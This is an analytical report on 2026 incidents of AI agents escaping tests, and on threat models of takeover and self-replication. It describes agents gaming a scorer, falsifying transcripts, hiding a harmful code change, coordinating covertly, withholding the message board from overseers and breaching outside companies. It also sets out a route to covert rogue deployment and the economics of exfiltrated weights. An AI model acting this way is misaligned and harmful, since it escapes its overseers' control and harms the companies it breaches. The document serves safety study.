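A smaller finding is more relevant to lasting access than the attack is. An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Each agent had only its own run, but later agents found the messages and used what the earlier one had left. Agents could pass on access this way only while AISI kept starting new ones with the same task and an open connection, and it stopped when AISI ended the runs.

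AISI acknowledges that the conditions were unusual. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

Later work makes the charitable reading less plausible. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes two analyses that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued the attack even when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Anthropic restarted the run many times from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The replays began at a point already known to lead to an attack, so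 83% is not the model's general rate of attack. The gap between the models is more informative and suggests that training can make a large difference.

### Why one maintainer gave way and the other refused

Both attackers used invented people to pressure a volunteer, but they asked for different things. In the xz case, the invented complainers asked Collin to give more responsibility to Jia Tan, a contributor who had already helped him, a reasonable request to make of an overworked man. Nobody asked Collin to approve a backdoor, and by the time one existed, Jia Tan could publish without permission. The AI agent was a stranger that asked a maintainer to accept malicious code directly, and a second stranger vouched for the code after somebody had called it malware.

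The refusal in July is good evidence that an ordinary review can stop a stranger in a hurry, but weak evidence that it can stop an attacker who has spent two years being useful. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

Speed would not have helped the agent much in earning a maintainer's trust. A model could probably write two years' worth of Jia Tan's mostly small contributions in a day or two, but a maintainer who trusts people because they have behaved well for a long time can't trust someone overnight, however good their code is. This favours the view that lasting gains need continued effort.

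An AI system might get around the wait to earn a project's trust in one of two ways. It could take over the account of someone the project already trusts, though the real owner might notice. Or it could start building a good reputation in several hundred projects at once, which would be far beyond a single human attacker. The second plan needs agents that run for a year or more without anyone stopping them, so a brief window could be long enough to start it but not to finish it.

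### An hour on a public registry

A week before AISI published its report, Anthropic disclosed intrusions that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach had prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, far below AISI's rate, but AISI had opened the connection deliberately. In Anthropic's tests, a misconfiguration had left a connection open, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access.

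In one of the six runs, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers download Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

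PyPI's security software automatically removed the package after an hour, but the stolen credentials could still give access for months. To cancel them, the company had to change them, which required someone to know about the theft. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and the intrusions had begun in April, about three months before Anthropic found them.

Each run ended, so no agent remained to use that access. Anthropic saw no sign that a model had copied itself out or was pursuing a goal of its own. The stolen credentials may have kept working with nobody able to exploit them, as with the computers that still carried Conficker in 2011. An agent that had kept running, or had left the credentials where a later agent would look, would have been in a stronger position.

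The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and it continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. AISI also found that Mythos 5 continued even when told the truth, which is a further reason not to rely on a model's restraint.

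### Two cases from the autumn

An AI hacking tool that a security researcher was testing got out of its test environment and into the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). Five days later an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system, but by then the tool had finished downloading customers' names, contact details and support conversations.

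The researcher came forward and said it had been an accident. WorkOS and an outside investigator used his technical evidence to confirm that his tool was responsible. He also said he had deleted the data and shared it with nobody. WorkOS could block the tool from its systems, but it couldn't retrieve data that had already been copied out, so the harm depended on his honesty and good sense.

A human attacker was behind the other case from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations whose systems it hosted. The agent gained one foothold, then a second, and when security software blocked one of its methods, it changed its approach without being told to. The security firm Malbear Labs, which published the research in November,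 found the operation because the attacker had left a folder of the agent's records open to the internet.

The agent reported that it had reached millions of patient records, but Malbear's account doesn't say whether any victim confirmed this. Records of the operation make clear that the agent carried out the intrusion, while the operator chose the targets, put some machines off-limits and occasionally checked in with messages as short as "Go on". For two weeks, the operation needed almost no other human effort.

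## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had asked them to. Over several weeks the agents gained access, lost it and regained it, so the case shows what happens to an AI system's short-term gains when people check on them.

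The dates and most of the technical facts come from OpenAI's report on the incident, published in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why during part of the incident, from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three outside investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published, and confirming it was outside their remit.

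### From a missing file to control of a server

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and many of them were supposed to have no internet access. They could download ordinary software from an internal package server. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get and left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and left their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could write to one another without breaking into anything.

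By 26 May, agents had found a way through the server to the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet use around that time, but OpenAI's report doesn't mention any action that followed.

A month later, on 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym obtained administrator rights on the package server. They created user accounts there that would keep working after those agents had finished. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

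The agents held that control for about eight days and lost it because their own traffic grew so heavy that the server went down late on 4 July. Staff investigated on 5 July, found the unauthorised accounts, took the server offline the same day and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server went into service on 6 July, without the old messages and with the known weaknesses blocked. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered, although the on-call staff had identified it more than a week before.

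### A second way in

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC, and by 00:06 agents had reached the public internet through the rebuilt server. Later that day they set up a new message board.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day agents used user accounts like these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain some of the company's own credentials. By that afternoon they were running commands on its production machines. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

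In all, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. One agent proposed a change to the company's source code, but it never reached the company's products. On 13 July, agents regained administrator rights on OpenAI's package server, a week after staff had rebuilt it.

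The attack was already shrinking by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as its main coordinators. Nobody has explained why. The investigators think an outside process shut the agents down, because none of them had discussed running out of budget at that time. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. One of these guessed the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

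### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with its package server. Agents running on a different internal model had found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators again. They then took control of the surrounding cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. Much of this happened after the alert. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.

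OpenAI staff discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. They contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation and had come across the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and blocked all runs of ExploitGym. It disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the family of models involved, but on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too.

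### What the agents were trying to do

In an ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone in. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

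OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the answer. They spent days looking for a way to fool that scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no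 such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night.

On either account, the agents wanted a passing score and targeted Hugging Face only as a means to get one. One leading agent hoped to find a link between the company's systems and the test it was taking, and seems to have lost interest when other agents reported that there was none.

These findings are less certain because the investigation was limited. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These readers made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't catch for a while, and they may have described the behaviour of the agents in the transcripts too charitably or made their coordination look more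 impressive than it was. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications by agents trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text.

They couldn't question the main research model, and the events of 19 July were outside their remit. So the finding about motive is fairly solid for the attack on Hugging Face, but it doesn't cover the agents that got furthest into OpenAI's own systems. The timeline in OpenAI's report suggests that those agents had similar aims. Three minutes before staff began stopping the tests, an agent captured the data its task required. Agents controlled the cluster by then, and they were still working on the test.

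### What outlasted each agent

Each agent stopped when its fixed budget ran out, but its messages remained. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared, and the first agent sent it a file of notes. The second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

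Some agents risked ruining their own scores to get information for the others. Cotra describes several in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. One had plenty of budget left but expected the scorer to fail it anyway. It reasoned that sacrifice was "rational" because "our own utility may be already near zero."

This weakens the argument from short time horizons, because a project can last longer than any agent working on it. Barak and Edelman's follow-through doesn't have to come from the agent that made the first gain if successors can find its notes and carry on. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worries that AI systems are both better than people at coordinating and much faster. But Wijk and colleagues report that these agents sometimes fell into conflict, and that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped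 them. The agents' search for a general way past the scorer had still not succeeded by 13 July.

Credentials also lasted. Every agent that read the board could use the 14 that one agent found on 10 July. On 19 July, agents on the second model used key material from earlier activity, and the agents that had found it no longer needed to be running.

The third thing was a habit learned in training. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that had been in training while the first board existed. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply as training went on. The training had sometimes rewarded this communication. Rebuilding the server erased the messages but didn't affect what the model had learned, which was stored in its weights.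 The agents might still have thought of a message board without this training, since the first agents did, but OpenAI thinks the training made the idea more likely to occur to them. Related experiments, on traits passed between models, test whether a habit can survive into models trained later.

The messages, credentials and habit persisted without further effort from the original agents, but they gave nobody any power unless OpenAI kept starting new agents in the same environment. What the agents left inside Hugging Face may have been closer to a self-sustaining action. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, quotes Hugging Face's technical report as describing a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes". Deleting individual pieces of such a fleet wouldn't have stopped it, and Patel says the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. The fleet probably consisted of programs that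 carried out the agents' commands and included no copies of the model. If so, it could have kept running for some time but couldn't have decided what to do next.

### Alarms without understanding

The case supports the view that brief gains in influence tend not to last, because people quickly removed the agents' access once they understood its extent. OpenAI took its server offline on the day it found the unauthorised accounts. Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they first ran code on its machines. On 20 July, OpenAI deleted the latest administrator account about 13 hours after an alert on 19 July. No unauthorised account is known to have survived any of these clean-ups.

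The agents also made little effort to hide from people, which made them easier to counter. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they barely thought about humans. They overloaded a server they needed, and on 19 July their activity set off an alarm.

But the defenders depended heavily on that noise. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble on 26 May, 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and the company only worked out what was going on the last time. By then Hugging Face had discovered the attack, ended it and announced it.

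The failure on 27 June is the most instructive because it shows that a verification bottleneck only stops an actor if the people checking understand what they are looking at. They had the authority to stop the run and had correctly identified the test, the message board and the route to other machines. But they apparently didn't see that hundreds of separate agents might be building on one another's work, or what that could lead to. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says in its report that behaviour like this doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

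The clean-up on 5 July went further, removing the accounts and blocking the known weaknesses, but agents were back on the internet within hours of the tests resuming. The clean-up had left in place the impossible tasks, a model trained to persist and a server that all the agents could still reach.

Barak's hope that copies of a model won't conspire also looks weaker after July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Cotra says that the few agents that considered telling people about the board decided against it. Ten copies of such a model assigned to watch one another wouldn't be ten independent monitors. Barak's narrower claim, that models misbehave in ways related to their assigned task, fits the case well, but here that misbehavior included breaking into another company to pass a test.

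OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. It is extending the use of automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule might well have stopped the run on 27 June. The claim about the monitors is less certain, because OpenAI made it after studying this incident. The monitors also depend on agents continuing to reason in words that people and other models can read.

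### Cotra's route to a takeover

Days after the investigators published their report, Cotra argued in a personal essay that the incident was more than half of the way to a full AI takeover. She was measuring from the cheating publicly known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass or open an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. Since then, agents had gone from cheating alone to cooperating by the hundred on projects that lasted longer than any one of them. Cotra thinks another advance of the same size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company. From there, she sees a takeover developing in five steps:

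- Agents set up a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company, using a small part of its computing power.
- They compromise the systems that people would use to find and remove it.
- They bring newer and more capable models into the group, either by contacting them directly or by tampering with their training data.
- The company hands over more and more of its work to AI systems, until the group controls the company's operations and the development of its next models.
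- Governments and armies come to depend on those models, which lets the group seize hard power.

Cotra's argument is one of the most complete cases that a brief window could be enough. Volt Typhoon had to keep paying people to maintain its access, but in her account the company under attack does most of the later work. It supplies the computing power, trains better models and delegates more work, all for its own reasons. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a hidden group of 100 to 10,000 agents could "hitch a ride on the intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

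Her "more than half" is a judgment of distance, which is easy to mistake for a probability. If the first step has already happened and each of the other four has an 80% chance of following, the chance of a takeover is about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. Nobody has good grounds for choosing either number. The steps also aren't independent, because agents that could compromise a company's monitoring would probably find the next step easier.

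The route also depends on how soon AI takes over AI research. Patel suggests that this may not happen in earnest until the 2030s. Cotra says that she also has a wide range of dates in mind, but that a hidden group could wait. The longer it waits, the more likely it is to be discovered. With a steady 1% chance of discovery each week, about 59% of hidden deployments would remain undiscovered for a year, but at 10% a week fewer than one in 200 would. Cotra's second step is therefore crucial, because agents that control the monitoring can lower the weekly risk.

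METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, playing a rogue model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the way they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of that time.

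It is also unclear why agents that were only trying to pass a test would go on to recruit the next generation of models. Cotra answers that almost any aim gives agents a reason to acquire general resources, and the agents in July did collect credentials, internet access and computing power for use in many different projects. A group of agents that could start new ones might also change over time, as the versions best at keeping themselves running came to dominate. This is plausible but goes well beyond what anyone observed. As of June, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power, and the events of July are not clearly such a case.

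The main disagreement is whether the agents' lack of interest in people was a lasting trait or an accident of the situation. Cotra thinks it was probably an accident. The paper the agents read described an automated scorer, so they tried to fool one. She expects they would have worked just as hard to deceive people if the paper had said that people would check the results. The same models can evidently reason about people when chatting with them. In one case, an agent gave a harmful change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, apparently because a person might read it.

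Researchers could test this by rerunning the main model with a different description of who checks the results. They currently can't, because OpenAI has encrypted the model and cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. That was a natural precaution and ended whatever influence the model still had, but Cotra considers it a mistake because the model would be very useful for studying how such behaviour arises.

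### A six-month forecast of the first step

Cotra also made a much narrower forecast than her argument about takeover. She expects that within about six months of August 2026, or by roughly the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she added that this assumes the companies' security does not improve dramatically. The forecast is about capability, so it could be correct even if no agent tries.

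Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover in six months, and objected that the usual means in such scenarios, such as robot armies, wouldn't exist by then. On 30 August she expanded the essay to explain the later steps, but gave no date for them. The dispute about robots has little bearing on whether a few hundred agents could hide in a data centre.

METR had already found that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it able to withstand a company's determined effort to shut it down. Cotra forecasts that agents will soon be able to make such a deployment robust.

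The events of July are weaker evidence for the forecast than they may seem. The agents involved weren't a rogue deployment, because people at OpenAI had started them all and given each a budget. Cotra thinks if an agent had found an easy way to start more agents, it would have told the others and they would have used it. She believes the agents she studied lacked the necessary permissions, but that those of 19 July may have had them. OpenAI's report doesn't mention those agents trying to start others.

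Sceptics also ask how hundreds of extra agents could go unnoticed when computing power is so scarce and expensive. That objection is reasonable for a large deployment, but a small one would be a minor expense for a company that starts tens of thousands of agents for a single test. OpenAI also took weeks to understand what agents it had started itself were doing.

Other critics argued that the incident was unsurprising, because a model trained to succeed by any means will cheat when it faces an impossible task. They saw a series of engineering failures that better engineering could fix. This diagnosis may be right, but it is reassuring only if companies can find such faults before their agents do. Later analyses, published by AISI and Anthropic in October, also make it harder to blame one company's faulty test, because they describe Mythos 5 continuing to attack a target it knew to be a real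 person.

*'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the breach the first known case of a company losing control of its AI systems so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony for a person. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that Cotra's essay was one of two new accounts that revived debate about whether lawmakers should speed up work on ways to pace the development of advanced models.

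It may be hard to tell whether her forecast has come true. The public learned of the July incident because the agents attacked an outside company, which announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Agents that stayed inside their developer's systems would give no outsider a reason to investigate. If nobody has reported a covert deployment by March 2027, agents may have been unable to create one, may never have tried, or may have created one that nobody has found yet.

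## Copied model weights

The AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026 stopped when their budgets ran out or someone ended their runs. As far as anyone knows, none had copied out the weights of the model it ran on. An agent that had done so could have kept running elsewhere, which is why weight exfiltration is the leading example of a self-sustaining action. To judge the example, we need to know whether anyone can take a copy back and whether the copy can keep running without help.

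### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a big technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

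The link led to a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file pass pieces of it on to others, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents, and that someone had asked Meta to add a link to one on its own GitHub research page. Meta sent takedown requests for such links, but these couldn't remove files that people had already saved on their own computers. gHacks' *Brace for impact* shows a post from 4 March by a user who had finished the download and was running the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). This version needed about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an expensive gaming card could provide.

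Whoever posted the link didn't need to do anything more. Strangers copied and ran the model because they wanted it for themselves. The leak was a fully self-sustaining action, but it gave the leaker no power over Meta or anyone who downloaded the files.

People expected both good and bad uses. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the time, warned of spam, scams and propaganda, but argued that earlier open models had done much more good than harm so far. It also pointed out that, after the leak, Meta's copyright mostly restrained the wrong people. Stanford researchers had trained a version of LLaMA called Alpaca to follow instructions, but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Anyone willing to ignore the copyright could use the leaked files.

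Copies of the leaked weights surely still exist, but they lost their value for most purposes less than five months after the leak. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a better model that most businesses could download and use for free, and Llama 3 followed in April 2024.

The LLaMA case is strong evidence that nobody can recall a model once the public has it, but weak evidence about an AI system that escapes by itself. LLaMA ran only when a person started it, and it didn't have to pay for computers because thousands of people willingly provided them.

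### Copying and running

Copying weights takes a connection, some storage and a few minutes or hours. The copy is as good as the original, and anyone who has it can make more. Running the model takes electricity, processors with enough memory, somebody to fix what breaks, and a host, such as a cloud company, that doesn't cut the model off. The model stops as soon as one of these fails.

Defenders can therefore stop a copied model without getting rid of it. If a cloud company closes the account, the model stops running, but a copy of the weights on a forgotten disk could sit inactive for a year and then be run again.

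A model's size greatly affects how easily defenders can do this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some of the most advanced models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. They have to run in data centres, where they are easier to monitor and shut down. Import AI (2025) also says that large models need so much computing power that a small number of providers host them and can decide what happens to them. The newsletter adds that people are learning to join different kinds of home computers into one cluster, which would weaken that control somewhat.

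### The rent

If an escaped model needed eight rented processors at $2.50 an hour each, it would have to pay about $14,600 a month, based on about 730 hours in a month.

More recent figures come from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety group Palisade Research. The study puts the rent for two H100s, a common type of data-centre processor, at $5 to $8 an hour. Those two processors were enough to run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a 122-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone may download. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller and newer model, needs a single A100, an older processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

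Memory determines the minimum number of GPUs needed to run a model with 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 5,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 63 H100s, which takes eight servers with eight GPUs each. The table gives the monthly rent at these prices.

| Model | Processors | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $730–1,460 |
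| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | $3,650–5,840 |
| A model that fills one server | 8 H100s | $14,600–23,360 |
| A model with 5 trillion parameters | 64 H100s | $116,800–186,880 |

These figures are rough. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the last row, usually with some loss of quality, and newer processors hold more than 80 gigabytes. The servers can also handle many requests at once, so one installation could run a group of agents. But the table leaves out storage, failed machines and the cost of starting again whenever a host closes an account.

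### What an escaped model could earn

At $50 an hour, a model on one A100 would have to sell 15 to 29 hours of programming a month to cover its hardware rental, and a model that fills one server would have to sell about 290 to 470. The largest would need to earn as much as 15 to 23 full-time programmers. None of this looks impossible for agents that can do a week of skilled work in much less time.

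An escaped model would have difficulty finding customers who will pay $50 an hour. Customers can rent the same model, or a better one, directly from its developer. As long as they can, they have little reason to pay an unknown supplier much more than the cost of the computing power, so honest work would barely cover that cost. The escaped model might charge more by pretending to be a person, but it would have to keep up the pretence with every client and with the bank.

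Trials don't settle how well an AI agent would do in business. Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run vending machines in its offices, with people reviewing its purchases and doing the physical work. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that Claudius lost "quite a bit of money". Employees kept cheating it, and one got $200 from it by claiming it had already promised a discount. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs later gave Claudius an AI chief executive to stop it from ruining the business.

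Newer models have done better in simulation. In the start-up test by He and colleagues, the best model gained an average of about $89,000 a month, enough to rent three to six full servers. But few of the models made money reliably, and the simulated clients had no reason to ask who was behind the company. Strangers dealing with an agent that can't call the police would probably act less like those clients and more like staff who trick a vending machine for fun.

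One successful fraud could replace years of steady earning. The roughly $25 million that criminals took from the engineering firm Arup would rent the largest installation in the table for 11 to 18 years. The agent would have to move the money before a bank froze it, and then spend it on computers without attracting attention. The Arup criminals apparently moved the money in time, but they were people and probably already had accounts and accomplices.

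An installation that earns only enough to pay its rent also can't fund new copies, so it can't replace any that are lost. Suppose instead that it earns one and a half times its rent and saves the surplus for the first month's rent on another. It can then start one new copy every two months, or about 0.12 a week. If more than about 12% of copies were removed each week, eventually none would be left.

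### RepliBench and what followed

In 2024 METR introduced "rogue replication" as a separate class of threat, which Air and colleagues describe as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. AISI then built a set of tests for the skills involved. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides these skills into four areas: getting hold of the weights, setting up copies on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping those computers for a long time without coming back under human control. The abstract gives the number of tasks as 86, in 20 families, while AISI's announcement gives both 86 and 65.

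Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries. If the tries were independent, a model that succeeded only about 7% of the time would score 50%. That success rate is good enough in a test, where failure has no consequences, but much less useful for stealing weights from a guarded server, where a few failures may alert someone.

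Black and colleagues concluded that the models of that time posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves. According to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, the models handled cloud companies' websites and cryptocurrency payments well, and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They all failed the identity check that a bank might require of a new customer, and had trouble with realistic defences around the weights and with setting up copies that would keep working. The announcement suggests that better image generation would soon help with identity checks. A person willing to lend an identity could remove that obstacle immediately.

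AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were still much better at obtaining money and computers than at setting up copies on those computers and holding on to them. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

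So the weakest scores were on the part of the job that a self-sustaining action needs most. These figures are over a year old, so it would be a mistake to rely on them for long. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also cautions that even a model that passed every test might not be able to replicate outside the tests, or might never try.

### Replication experiments in 2026

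In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported testing most of the sequence in one go. They told agents to break into another computer and set up a working AI model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its attempts, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of its attempts.

These rates leave out cases where the model refused to try. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and if we count refusals as failures, its rate falls to 15%. Opus 4.6's rate falls only to about 72%.

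The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than copies of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. The test shows that they could install a model, but not whether they could steal their own weights from Anthropic or OpenAI, which is probably the hardest part of copying itself for a leading model.

Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself in 19% of its attempts and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

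A chain like this is less robust than it looks in the demonstration. When Air and colleagues measured the larger Qwen model one machine at a time, it succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With one attempt at each machine, it would complete the chain about one time in 1,000. Copies that can keep trying would do far better, as long as failed attempts don't alert anyone.

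The targets were also easy. Each had a single deliberate weakness and no defences, and the agents knew where to find it. Each target also had processors that could run the model, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He said a company with even moderate monitoring would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network every time the agent took over a machine. He knew of no case of this happening in the wild. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, another expert said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't currently replicate this way because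 it needs too much computing power.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said that we are fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI system, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. The experiment supports his claim on the installation step, where performance improved greatly within one year. It gives little support to the rest of the claim, and there aren't thousands of unguarded computers on the internet that can run a leading model.

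### Models on stolen and cheap computers

An agent that runs on computers it has taken over doesn't have to pay for computing power. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that ran open-weight models on infected machines and used the models to work out how to attack other machines. Older worms used fixed methods, so people could stop them by fixing the weaknesses they relied on, but this worm chose its attack to fit each target. Import AI quotes the researchers' conclusion that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical."

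"Self-sustaining" fairly describes how the worm gets its computing power. Using infected machines saves it the cost of renting computers, but it depends on the machines' owners not noticing that their processors are busy. That makes it more likely to be discovered than a customer who rents computers and pays on time.

Very cheap devices might go unwatched for longer. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves across smart ovens and television boxes. No one could shut off such a population from a central point. According to Nolan, Anthropic got a model with 26 billion parameters to run slowly across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each.

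GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight devices in a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but couldn't combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The smaller models did better when earlier copies left them notes. Nolan reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. OpenAI's agents had similarly gained from one another's messages in July.

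Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project, objected that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. The testers' software started the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. These are good reasons to doubt that such a worm is weeks away. They matter less to what happens once one exists, because insecure devices are common and a criminal could supply the instruction.

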